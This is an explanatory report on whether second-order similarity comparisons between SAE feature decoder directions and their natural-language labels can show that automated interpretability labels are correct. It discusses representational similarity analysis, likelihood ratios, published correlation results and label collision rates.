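# Second-order similarity comparisons as evidence that interpretability labels are correct

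## How labels and features are compared by their similarities

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained neural networks, and much of their work is labeling the units in them. They look at what makes each unit active and give it a short description in plain language, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". Other AI models now write most of these descriptions, because a single network can need tens of thousands of them. Some of the descriptions are wrong, and researchers have no set of correct ones to check them against.

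A second-order comparison is one way to check labels without already knowing the correct ones. The researcher measures how similar the units are to one another inside the network and how similar their labels are in meaning, then checks whether the two sets of similarities agree. The assumption is that if the labels are good, similar units should have labels with similar meanings. The procedure comes from neuroscience, where it is called representational similarity analysis (RSA) and is used to compare brains with models or with other brains.

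People disagree about how much such agreement shows. It may support the descriptions, or only a failure to agree may be informative. Or wrong descriptions may agree with the network just as well as right ones, which would make the check far weaker than it looks. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what goes into the comparison.

### Features and their labels

A *feature* is a unit inside the network that researchers treat as one thing to explain, such as a single neuron. Single neurons are often hard to describe in a phrase because they become active on unrelated inputs. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. Each neuron therefore takes part in representing many concepts.

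Many researchers have therefore moved from neurons to directions. When a language model processes a text, its state at a given layer and a given token (a word or a piece of one) is a long list of numbers, the activation. If one treats that list as a vector, a direction in the space of such vectors is a fixed blend of neurons. The standard tool for finding directions worth naming is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), an extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, write the result in essentially this form:

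$$\hat{x} \approx \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed activation, $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active on this token, $b$ is a constant offset, and $v_i$ is the feature's *decoder direction*, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training moves the reconstruction closer to the true activation and penalises the total size of the $f_i$, so that most of them are zero on any one token. The $v_i$ are convenient to compare because, unlike the $f_i$, they don't change from token to token once training is over.

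*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that directions nobody could interpret would satisfy that training objective just as well as readable ones. The labels are added afterwards by an *explainer*, which is whatever model or method writes them.

The usual explainer works from examples. Researchers run a large body of text through the network, collect the excerpts that activate the feature most, and ask a language model what they have in common. The model's answer is the feature's *label*. In an illustration from Feldhus and Kopf, the excerpts include one about someone's strongest childhood memories and one about the rewarding side of a career, and the label is "Personal experiences or opinions".

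For their interpretability scores, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, show the explainer a feature's 20 strongest excerpts and point out the peak token in each, but hide the activation values. They ask for one sentence of at most 15 words. The limit is meant to stop the explainer from listing several unrelated triggers for a muddled feature, since such a list would predict the feature's behaviour rather well without naming any single thing.

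Another kind of explainer works without the excerpts. He and colleagues insert the decoder direction itself into a language model that they have trained to describe such vectors in words. This matters for a second-order comparison because labels made directly from the vectors could inherit the vectors' similarities whether or not the labels are right.

### The comparison, step by step

van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, break RSA into four stages: estimate an activity pattern for each item, compute the dissimilarity between every pair of items, compare the resulting tables, and work out how uncertain the result is. Applied to features and labels, the part up to the score goes like this.

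1. Choose the items, say *n* features that each have a label.
2. For every pair of features, compute how dissimilar their decoder directions are. A common measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The results fill an *n*-by-*n* table, the feature RDM (*representational dissimilarity matrix*).
3. Turn each label into a *text embedding*, a vector that a language model assigns to a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
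4. For every pair of labels, compute how dissimilar the embeddings are. This gives a second *n*-by-*n* table, the label RDM.
5. Correlate the two tables, entry by entry. Each table is symmetric and has zeros down its diagonal, so only the entries above the diagonal go in, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. The correlation is the *match score*.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses almost exactly this method. Its items are ten semantic dimensions on which humans and language models had rated words. Each source of ratings yields a 10-by-10 table of 1-minus-cosine values, and the paper compares the tables using Spearman's correlation over the 45 entries above the diagonal.

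Forty-five pairs are easy to handle. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million, so in practice researchers work with a sample.

Spearman's correlation depends only on the rank order of the dissimilarities, while Pearson's depends on their values. Researchers use both, and the two can give quite different results on the same data, as the worked example below shows.

What the feature RDM shows also depends on how similarity is measured. A high cosine between two decoder directions means that the features write in similar directions when they are active. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that a high cosine does not show whether the features are active on the same tokens or whether one affects the other. Two features could fire on the same sentences and still have decoder directions at right angles, so measuring similarity by shared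 firing would produce a different RDM from the same features.

### Why "second-order"

There is no obvious way to compare a label directly with its feature using vectors. The feature's decoder direction is in the network's activation space, while the label's embedding is in another model's text space. The two vectors usually have different numbers of dimensions, and their coordinates don't correspond.

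The researcher instead compares relations, setting the distance between features A and B beside the distance between their labels. This requires neither shared axes nor a fitted translation between the two spaces, a property that van den Bosch and colleagues single out as critical to the method. Similarly, one can check a road map in kilometres against a railway timetable in hours without knowing which way is north, because towns that are close on the map should mostly be a short ride apart.

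The idea predates current neural networks. In *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2019) describe it as "distance between distances". They trace it to Shepard and Chipman's "second-order isomorphism" in 1970, and credit representational similarity analysis (RSA) to Kriegeskorte and colleagues in 2008.

A drawback of comparing without shared axes is that the score doesn't reflect changes that preserve the distances. If one applied the same rotation to every decoder direction, the features would point elsewhere but the feature RDM would stay the same.

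### Features as items, or inputs as items

The five steps above take features as the items. Zhang and Wang ran this version on a large scale. They collected the strongest excerpts for each feature, had a language model write the labels, embedded the labels with sentence-BERT (a language model built for comparing sentences, which gives 384 numbers per label), and set the similarity of the labels against the cosine of the decoder directions. Over 95,206 feature pairs from 136 SAEs, the Spearman correlation was 0.42. It was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs taken one at a time, with a median of about 0.43, so a handful of odd SAEs did not produce it. (They used similarities where RSA uses dissimilarities. Subtracting both from 1 leaves the correlation as it was.)

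A correlation of 0.42 is a real tendency with a lot of scatter. Zhang and Wang relied on the labels to show that decoder cosine is a fair stand-in for shared meaning. Using the same correlation to check the labels requires the reverse assumption, that decoder cosine tracks shared meaning, and the correlation alone can't justify either assumption.

The features version also works on brains. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, labelled 438 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques and 205 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. For each neuron, they used a predictive model of its responses to screen 1.2 million images for the 15 that should activate it most. They then had a language model condense captions of those images into a short description. They reasoned that neurons with related tuning occupy related positions in the population,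 so if language captures the tuning, it should preserve those relations as well as describe each neuron.

They then built neuron-by-neuron similarity tables and took the Pearson correlation of the upper triangles. The correlation between descriptions and neural activity was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, both far above what shuffled neurons gave. The neural side of this comparison uses the activity of the whole recorded population in response to each neuron's most activating images, because brains have no decoder directions to compare.

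The other version uses inputs as the items, which is closer to how neuroscientists have mostly used RSA. Abdou and colleagues, for instance, used 2,368 sentences as items and compared layers of two language encoders using 2,368-by-2,368 tables of how far apart each layer placed each pair of sentences. Applying this version to labels requires a description of what each individual activation contains, meaning the network's state at a particular token in a particular text.

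Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce such descriptions by training one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of text and another copy to turn the text back into an activation. To run the inputs version on these descriptions, one would build one RDM from a thousand activations and another from the embeddings of their descriptions, then correlate the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead train with a criterion that scores a description by how close the rebuilt activation comes to the original. This requires a learned mapping from text back into activation space, which a second-order comparison does not need.

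The two versions test different things. When the items are features, each label describes one dictionary entry and must hold for every text on which that feature fires, and one bad label affects all *n* − 1 pairs that include it. When the items are inputs, each description covers everything the network represents at one moment, which may be a blend of many features. Feature labels could therefore do well while descriptions of single activations do badly, or the reverse.

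### A worked example

The following example is an invention, small enough to check by hand. Four features, A, B, C and D, carry the labels "dog breeds", "cats", "Python errors" and "JavaScript syntax". Suppose all four labels are correct. Four features make six pairs:

| Pair | Labels | Feature dissimilarity | Rank | Label dissimilarity | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
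| AB | dog–cat | 0.30 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| CD | Python–JavaScript | 0.40 | 2 | 0.35 | 2 | 0 |
| BD | cat–JavaScript | 0.80 | 3 | 0.85 | 6 | 9 |
| AD | dog–JavaScript | 0.85 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 |
| AC | dog–Python | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 0 |
| BC | cat–Python | 0.95 | 6 | 0.70 | 3 | 9 |

With no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 minus six times the sum of the squared rank differences, divided by *m*(*m*² − 1), where *m* is the number of pairs. The squared differences add up to 18 and *m* is 6, so the match score is

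$$1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{6 \times 35} = 1 - \frac{18}{35} = 0.486$$

The score is still below a half even though all the labels are correct. The whole loss comes from two pairs. The cat feature is nearer to JavaScript than to Python in the network, but nearer to Python in the text embedding. Neither ordering seems wrong, since cats aren't clearly more similar to one programming language than the other. The order of such pairs is close to arbitrary, but Spearman's correlation gives it the same weight as the order of pairs that do have a correct order.

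Pearson's correlation on the same six pairs is 0.94. In both columns, the two pairs within a topic have far lower values than the four pairs that cross from animals to code. Pearson's correlation reflects the size of that gap, which the ranks ignore. These labels therefore look mediocre or excellent depending on which correlation is used, a detail many readers would skip over in a methods section. Neither number means much without knowing what wrong labels would have scored and how high the best possible labels could score.

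### What "correct" might mean

This report has so far used "correct" without defining it. The word could mean at least three things, and a label can be correct in one sense but not in another.

A label might be correct in the sense that someone who has read it can *predict when the feature fires* on new text. Most automated scoring tests this. However, accurate predictions don't show whether the label captures the feature or only something correlated with it, a weakness that Šekrst and Geld take from the OpenAI team that first automated the labelling of neurons. Neuroscientists have the same problem. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a search for the brain's response to ripeness in apples, using a variety in which the ripe ones tend to be red. Researchers could mistake a response to redness for a response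 to ripeness unless they also tested apples that are green when ripe.

A label might also be correct in the sense that it describes what the feature does to the output. One can test this by artificially turning the feature up and checking whether the network's output shifts as one would expect from the label. Pohl and colleagues likewise distinguish what a neural response carries information about from whether anything downstream uses it. The two do differ in language models. For several sets of labels, He and colleagues scored both how well the labels capture activating inputs and how well they reflect effects on the output. On one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B, labels from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher on inputs than those from He and colleagues' own explainer (86.33 against 84.33) but clearly lower on outputs (63.00 against 72.33).

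In the features version of the comparison, one similarity table is built from labels, which usually summarise the texts that activate each feature, and the other from decoder directions, which are what each feature adds to the network's activations when it is active. Expecting the two tables to match therefore assumes that features activated by similar texts also add similar directions. This assumption about the network is often reasonable, but where it fails, the tables can differ even though the labels are accurate.

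In the least demanding sense, a label is correct if it names the right topic area. He and colleagues give an example from the same Gemma model. The feature's default label on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", while their own label named the Dart programming language and its core library. A text that fitted the Dart label activated the feature at 135.54, above the recorded maximum of 80.589. A text about an HTML template, which fitted the Neuronpedia label, gave zero. The Neuronpedia label names the right topic area but is a poor guide to when the feature fires. Descriptions of single activations go wrong in a similar way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims in them were typically still faithful to the theme, as when a text mentions a dynasty and the description names a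 particular king who is not in it.

Labels that name only a feature's topic are common. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, shows that many distinct features fit the same explanation, and estimates that the average label supplies only about 70% of the information needed to identify its feature. Two features with the same label have a dissimilarity of exactly zero in a label RDM, however far apart their decoder directions are. This makes the ranking of close neighbours less accurate. It has much less effect on pairs with unrelated topics, such as code and cats, which probably make up most of the pairs in a random sample from a large dictionary. A set of labels could therefore have a respectable match score even if every label named the right topic but got the details wrong, such as "web development" for a feature about Dart.

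## The case that a match supports the labels

Researchers who take a match as support for a set of labels use an argument that two psychologists made about human minds in 1970. Philosophers and neuroscientists later reworked it to compare one brain or network with another. Its use on labels is more recent and differs from the earlier uses in one way that affects how much support a match can provide.

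### From the shapes of states to brain scans

Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that mental representations correspond to objects through the relations among them. Nothing in a person's head needs to be square when they think of a square, but whatever happens there should be more similar to what happens for a rectangle than to what happens for a flash of green light. Shepard and Chipman called this correspondence between two sets of relations a *second-order isomorphism*, as opposed to a first-order resemblance between one object and its representation.

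In their experiment, people judged how similar 15 US states were to one another in shape, in one condition from outlines and in another from the names alone. The two sets of judgments agreed closely, so people who read only the names seem to draw on a memory that preserves the relations among the real shapes.

Philosophers came to a similar idea in the 1990s, through a dispute that *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* retells in its supplement. Paul Churchland held that a brain represents an object as a pattern of activity over its neurons, which one can treat as a position in a space with many dimensions. One would then compare what two people mean by "dog" by comparing two positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that the two positions are never in the same space, because no two brains have the same number of neurons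 or the same wiring, and no two people have the same experiences. They wrote that Churchland's proposal "offers no robust account of content identity".

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare neural networks of different sizes. They trained networks with different numbers of hidden units and different input encodings on the same data, then compared how each network arranged the inputs relative to one another. The arrangements were similar. Their paper appeared in 2000, but Churchland had already welcomed the method in 1998 as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, provided one accepted similar content instead of identical content.

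Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had missed the point. Suppose one person rates dogs as small on a scale of size and medium on a scale of speed, while another rates them as small on a scale of usefulness and medium on a scale of furriness. Dogs have the same position on both pairs of scales, but the two people clearly represent dogs differently. Sceptics about labels make much the same objection today.

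In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini turned the approach into representational similarity analysis (RSA), making the table of dissimilarities the common format for brain recordings, computer models and behaviour such as similarity judgments.

In this earlier work, researchers normally knew which item in one system corresponded to which item in the other. For example, they showed a monkey and a model the same photographs, then tested whether both represented the same ones as similar. With labels, the pairing itself is uncertain. An explainer may have given feature 17 a label that belongs to a different feature. A match therefore supports the labels only to the extent that assigning the wrong ones would have made the match worse.

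### The argument as a likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher has computed a match score and found it clearly positive. Call that result *M*. Let *G* be the hypothesis that the labels are good, and *U* the hypothesis that they are unrelated to their features, as if someone had dealt them out at random. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two after seeing the result:

$$\frac{P(G \mid M)}{P(U \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid G)}{P(M \mid U)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(U)}$$

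The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the match is if the labels are good than if they are unrelated. Suppose good labels would score this high half the time and unrelated labels once in a thousand tries. The ratio is then 500, so someone who began at even odds should end at 500 to 1 in favour of good labels.

If the labels are unrelated to the features, a match is unlikely, because nothing would make the labels follow the network's geometry. If the labels are correct, a match is likely only if features with similar meanings also have similar decoder directions and the text embedding places labels with similar meanings close together. Neither condition is certain, and much of the evidence for the first comes from labels, which makes the argument circular.

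A match can support the labels despite this circularity. If two witnesses who have never spoken give the same unlikely description of a stranger, both become more credible, even if neither was trustworthy beforehand, because they are unlikely to have invented the same details. Similarly, a match would be surprising if the labels were random or if decoder directions had nothing to do with meaning, so it raises the probability that the labels and the geometry are both at least roughly right. This reasoning fails if the witnesses have read the same newspaper report, and the two tables may have a similar shared source if the explainer writes its labels from the same texts that define the features.

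A more basic limit is that the ratio compares good labels with unrelated ones, and hardly anyone believes that a whole set of labels is unrelated to its features. An explainer that has read a feature's 20 strongest excerpts will usually get the topic right. The comparison would catch some serious errors. For example, if a bug moved every label down one row in a file whose rows are in no particular order, each feature would get its neighbour's description and the match would disappear. For most purposes, however, the serious alternatives to "these labels are good" are hypotheses other than "these labels are unrelated to their features".

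One rival explanation is that the labels name only the topic. If such labels would reach the observed score 45% of the time, and fully accurate ones 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the match gives the researcher almost no evidence about which kind they have. The labels might also be wrong in a way that preserves the relations among them, or they might describe the texts accurately but reveal little about what the network does with them. The ratio of *G* to *U* provides no evidence for or against these explanations.

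Another possibility is that most of the labels are right and some are wrong. The similarity between two labels reflects the geometry only if both labels are right. Suppose that a fully correct set would score 0.60, and that an explainer gets one label in six wrong at random. Both labels are right in about (5/6)² of the pairs, or 69%, so the expected score drops to roughly 0.42, which is still clearly positive. The researcher can't estimate the share of wrong labels from that score without some idea of what perfect labels would score.

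### Why nearby features might mean similar things

Much of the enthusiasm for decoder geometry goes back to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. For a few features, they looked at which others had the closest decoder directions by cosine similarity.

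Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to features for other San Francisco sights, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County were somewhat further away. Features at greater distances were more abstractly related, such as those for tourist attractions elsewhere in the world, including the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye. They concluded that distance between decoder directions "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space".

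The neighbourhood of an immunology feature was organised in a similar way. One group of features concerned people with weakened immune systems, and from there the features shifted towards particular diseases in one direction and towards antibodies and vaccines in the other. Features for legal and social immunity formed a group well away from the rest. This separation is reassuring, because a geometry that merely reflected shared vocabulary might have mixed legal and medical immunity. A third neighbourhood, around inner conflict, had no clean clusters, but features for trade-offs still lay near features for opposing principles and fairly far from features for guilt and reluctance.

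These maps have one advantage over a bare correlation as evidence that nearby features mean similar things. Templeton and colleagues had tested the bridge feature's label separately, by rating how well it fitted the texts that activated the feature and by changing the feature's strength and observing the model's output. The label at the centre of that neighbourhood, at least, therefore didn't depend on the neighbouring features. The weakness is that the maps cover only three neighbourhoods among millions of features, and the researchers chose them because they were interesting. Templeton and colleagues encouraged readers to explore others but did not report a correlation between closeness and similarity of meaning.

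Other exceptions would remain even if the labels were good. Zhang and Wang describe two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model. One is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions are close, with a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output. But in a sample where one feature fired 316 times and the other 57 times, they fired together on only 7 tokens.

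Accurate descriptions of *when* these two features fire would make them look more different than their decoder directions do. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of pairs with closely aligned decoder directions likewise fired at largely separate positions. Each such pair makes a match slightly less likely even when every label is right. This lowers the numerator of the likelihood ratio, but the numerator stays well above the denominator.

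### What a correlation of 0.42 amounts to

Zhang and Wang measured this tendency across 136 SAEs, a larger scale than Templeton and colleagues attempted, and found a correlation of 0.42 between decoder cosine and label similarity. The SAEs had seven different designs and came from language models that are small by current standards, the largest being Google's Gemma-2-2B. When the SAEs were grouped by model or by design, the correlation was statistically significant in every group.

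The result also did not depend on how much text the explainer was given. The figure of 0.42 comes from labels written from 8-token excerpts around the point of strongest activation, and excerpts of 16, 32 and 64 tokens produced the same general trend.

This is close to conclusive evidence against the labels being unrelated to the features. I would treat the reported p-value, below 10⁻¹⁰, with some caution because the same feature can appear in many pairs, so the 95,206 pairs contain far fewer independent observations. The count of SAEs with positive correlations is more reliable evidence. If the labels had been shuffled within each SAE, the sign of each correlation would have been close to a coin toss, and the chance of at least 130 heads in 136 tosses is about 1 in 10³¹.

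The size of the correlation depends more on how the researchers selected the pairs. Zhang and Wang included pairs with "sufficiently distinct decoder directions", but they give no threshold for "sufficiently" in their description of the procedure. They used about 700 pairs per SAE, whereas the 80 features per SAE that they sampled for their interpretability scores would make 3,160. The filter can't have removed every close pair, because they report that pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7 had much more similar labels than pairs at 0.3 or below.

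The selection of pairs could have raised or lowered the correlation. Dropping near-duplicates would tend to lower it, because those pairs are the most likely to have near-identical labels. Including more close pairs than a random sample would usually raise it, because most pairs in a large dictionary have a cosine near zero and the extra close pairs widen the spread. A researcher who drew features at random from one dictionary and compared every pair therefore shouldn't expect to get the same 0.42.

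A rank correlation of 0.42 means that the ranking of pairs by decoder cosine accounts for about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variance in their ranking by label similarity. The rest comes from other sources, including vague labels, quirks of the text embedding and real differences between what a feature responds to and what it adds.

Given two pairs of features, one could guess that the pair with the closer decoder directions also has the more similar labels. If the two measures follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, this guess would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The advantage is unmistakable over thousands of pairs but slight for any particular pair, and a researcher who wants to know whether one label is wrong has only the pairs that include it.

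### Why averages look better than pairs

Zhang and Wang sort the pairs into bins by decoder cosine and plot the average label similarity in each bin. The averages rise steadily from bin to bin. Binning is a fair way to show that a trend exists and what shape it has, but averaging removes the scatter, so the relation looks much tighter than it is.

Suppose the correlation between cosine and label similarity across single pairs is 0.42. The trend then accounts for about 18% of the variance in label similarity, and scatter accounts for the rest. If we sort 95,000 pairs by cosine into ten equal bins and average the label similarity in each bin, every average covers 9,500 pairs. Averaging therefore cuts the variance due to scatter by a factor of 9,500 but leaves the trend nearly intact. The correlation between the ten averages and the cosine would be above 0.99, even though the pairs are the same.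 With only 20 pairs per bin, the expected correlation would still be about 0.9.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to check whether SAEs learn the same features each time. The team trained SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M from different random starting points and compared two of them, each with 16,384 features. An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labeled each feature from the ten excerpts that activated it most strongly, then rated the similarity of the two labels in each pair from 1 to 10. The paper reports averages of 20 ratings.

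| Decoder cosine of the pair | Number of pairs | Mean rating of label similarity, 20 pairs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The ratings rise at every step, and Song and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. The individual examples vary more. In the two lowest rows, one pair got a 6 because both labels were about symbols that mark off sections of code or mathematics. Another pair, with one label about the token "int" and the other about the word "Image", got a 2.

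At least half of the total increase in the mean comes at the last step, from 4.12 to 8.28. That top row contains 83% of the pairs, and many of them are probably the same feature learned twice. Two copies of a feature will have nearly the same strongest excerpts, so the same explainer will tend to write nearly the same label for both, even if the label is a poor one. The top row is good evidence that the labelling is repeatable. The middle rows, where the features are related but not copies, are closer to what a second-order comparison needs, and the labels there were only moderately similar.

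Unlike a full comparison of two tables, this design puts each feature in only one pair, with its best available partner, so the ratings don't show whether a feature is properly placed among all the others. And because GPT-4.1 both wrote and rated the labels, its phrasing habits could raise the ratings throughout.

### A case with known answers

The correct label for most features is unknown. The output neurons of an image classifier are an exception. ResNet-50, a widely used vision network, has 1,000 output neurons, one for each category it has learned to recognise, so the correct label for each neuron is the name of its category.

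In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) labelled all 1,000 neurons with a method they call Describe-and-Dissect. For each neuron, the method collects the images that activate it most, captions them with one model and uses a language model to condense the captions into several candidate labels. An image generator then produces new pictures for each candidate. The method chooses among the candidates based on how strongly their pictures activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the original images.

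To study how varied the labels were, Bai and colleagues drew 500 random pairs of these neurons. For each pair, they measured how similar the neurons' ten most activating images were and how similar their labels were. They measured label similarity with CLIP, a model that embeds both text and images. The correlation between the two similarities was 0.4406. They took this as a sign that their method gives similar labels to neurons with similar images and more varied labels to neurons with different ones, which is the simplest form of the argument that a match supports the labels.

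This correlation is easier to interpret than Zhang and Wang's because the pairs were random. If few of the pairs share a neuron, the margin of error puts the underlying correlation between roughly 0.37 and 0.51. The square of the reported correlation is 0.19, so the relation is about as weak as the one for SAE features. However, the two correlations measure different things. Bai and colleagues compared neurons through the images that activate them, without using the network's weights. Their labels also began as captions of such images, so we would expect some agreement between labels and images.

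Because the true category names are known, Bai and colleagues could also check the quality of the labels by computing the cosine between the sentence embeddings of each label and its category name. The average was 0.46 for their labels and 0.28 for those from MILAN, an older method that learned from descriptions written by people. So a correlation of 0.44 was obtained with labels that were decent but far from perfect.

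The supportive case needs evidence that the match falls as the labels get worse, and this network would be ideal for testing that. One could compute the match for the category names, the Describe-and-Dissect labels and the weaker MILAN labels, and check whether the scores fall in that order. Bai and colleagues report the correlation only for the Describe-and-Dissect labels. Their result fits the claim that better labels match better, but testing that claim requires comparing labels of different quality.

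Another of their experiments does favour second-order comparison, though they didn't run it for that purpose. They scored several sets of labels for a larger vision network, ResNet-152, by how close the labels were to descriptions people had written for the same neurons. Giving every neuron the single label "depictions" produced an average CLIP similarity of 0.786, higher than the 0.777 for their own labels, because a word that applies to any image is never very far from any description of one.

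A second-order comparison would not reward an explainer for giving every feature the same bland label, which is a real merit of the method. The dissimilarities between identical labels are all zero, so they cannot correlate with the network's dissimilarities. To get a match, an explainer has to give different labels to different features, and the differences between labels have to follow the differences in the network. Bland labels can therefore do well when researchers score them one at a time against human descriptions and still fail a second-order comparison.

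### Matches between layers, and three that failed

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and correlated the activations of every feature in one layer with those of every feature in the next. They had also tried comparing features by the cosine between their decoder directions, but dropped this after unpromising early results. They suspected that the network's internal coordinates might change from layer to layer, so the same direction might not keep the same meaning. GPT-3.5 wrote the feature labels, which came from Neuronpedia.

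Many features had a near-copy in the next layer. One chain of these features ran through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 or more at each step. Its labels included "Terms related to panic and anxiety", "instances of the word 'panic'" and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". The chain clearly counts as a match, and its labels share a general subject, but they differ on whether the feature responds to a word or to an emotion.

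The labels matched much less consistently for pairs of features that were not near-copies. One randomly sampled pair, with a correlation of 0.71, consisted of a feature for the surname "Mul" and a feature for the city of Varanasi. Another, at 0.76, combined technical jargon with musical instruments and genres. Balcells and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5's labels were often inaccurate, so such pairs may reflect bad labels, features that fire together without meaning the same thing, or both. One of the researchers went through pairs to find the correlation at which two features could count as equivalent, and put it at about 0.95.

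They also looked at pairs of features whose activations were almost perfectly correlated but whose labels were dissimilar. One feature was labelled "words related to a specific geographical location", while its counterpart in the next layer, with a correlation of 0.992, was labelled "the term 'ria' in various contexts". The tokens that activated the first feature most strongly showed that it also responded to "ria". A feature labelled "names followed by a country or position" actually responded to "aur", which matched its counterpart's label. A third, whose label was about padding and cushioning, responded to the words "pad" and "pads".

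Balcells and colleagues hoped that correlated features could help verify automatic labels in future. In these three cases, though, they used the failure to match to identify which labels to check, and the tokens to work out what was wrong.

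## The narrower case: a mismatch as a sign of bad labels

Balcells and colleagues used failed matches to pick out suspect labels. This suggests a more modest view, that the second-order comparison is better at exposing bad labels than at confirming good ones.

Accurate labels would produce a match, but so would labels that get only the topic right. A mismatch is harder to explain without a bad label. Suppose two features have nearly identical labels but decoder directions that are far apart. If both labels were precise and true, the features would mean almost the same thing, and it would be odd for them to add such different vectors to the network's activations. At least one label is probably broad enough to fit many features. A mismatch also shows the researcher which two labels to check, whereas a match score is one number for the whole set.

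Good labels can still produce a mismatch if features with the same meaning have different decoder directions. A mismatch is therefore weaker evidence against the labels if this happens often.

### Counting collisions

The most direct evidence comes from He and colleagues, who counted mismatches for three sets of labels on the same features. One set came from their own explainer, SAEExplainer, which works from decoder directions.

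For layer 15 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues first trained SAEExplainer to imitate the Neuronpedia labels of 20,000 features. SAEExplainer then wrote six candidate labels for each of 10,000 other features. A second model wrote four short texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score was the feature's strongest activation on any of those texts. Further training moved SAEExplainer towards the best candidate and away from a plausible one that scored clearly lower. A second round repeated this with new candidates. The training never compared one feature's label with another's, so it gave SAEExplainer no direct incentive to give different features different labels.

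He and colleagues then measured what one can call the *collision rate* (their own name is Feature Semantic Similarity Rate). They rank all pairs of features by decoder cosine and take the lowest 10% as the distant pairs, *D*. They also compute the similarity $s_{ij}$ of the two label embeddings in every pair and find the value $q_{90}$ that marks off the top 10%. The collision rate is the share of distant pairs whose labels are in that top 10%:

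$$\text{collision rate} = \frac{|\{(i,j) \in D : s_{ij} \ge q_{90}\}|}{|D|}$$

The test used 2,000 features that SAEExplainer had not seen in training. They form 1,999,000 pairs, of which 199,900 count as distant.

| Labels | Collision rate | Colliding pairs (approx.) | Mean label similarity of distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o-mini) | 15.92% | 31,800 | 0.475 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | 13,300 | 0.406 |
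| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 7,500 | 0.383 |

One example of a collision is a distant pair of features that Neuronpedia labeled by default as "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer described the first as HTML and CSS elements, especially those for styling and layout, and the second as code for seeding and migrating databases. Its labels would help a reader tell the features apart, while the default labels mostly convey that both relate to software.

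### Worse than shuffled labels

A natural baseline for the collision rate is about 10%. By definition, 10% of all pairs are in the top 10% for label similarity, and distant pairs would contain about the same share if label similarity were unrelated to decoder distance. Shuffling the labels among the features would also give a rate of about 10%.

Neuronpedia's default labels therefore did worse than shuffled labels would have, with about 11,800 more collisions. This is strange, because the labels clearly contain some information about their features.

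Broad labels alone can't explain a rate above 10%. If about 630 of the 2,000 features had some variant of "technical terms" as their label, pairs among those 630 would be enough to fill the top 10% for label similarity. But if their decoder directions were no further apart than usual, these pairs would also make up about 10% of the distant pairs, and the rate would stay at 10%. To reach 15.92%, pairs with such similar labels must be about 1.6 times as common among the distant pairs as among pairs in general. So the default labels seem to reuse the same vague phrases for features whose directions are unusually far apart. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini used stock wording because these features are hard to describe, but this is a guess, since He and colleagues did not analyse which features collided most.

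A flaw in the distance measure alone can't explain the higher rate, because the distant pairs were the same for all three sets of labels and the other two sets scored well below 10%.

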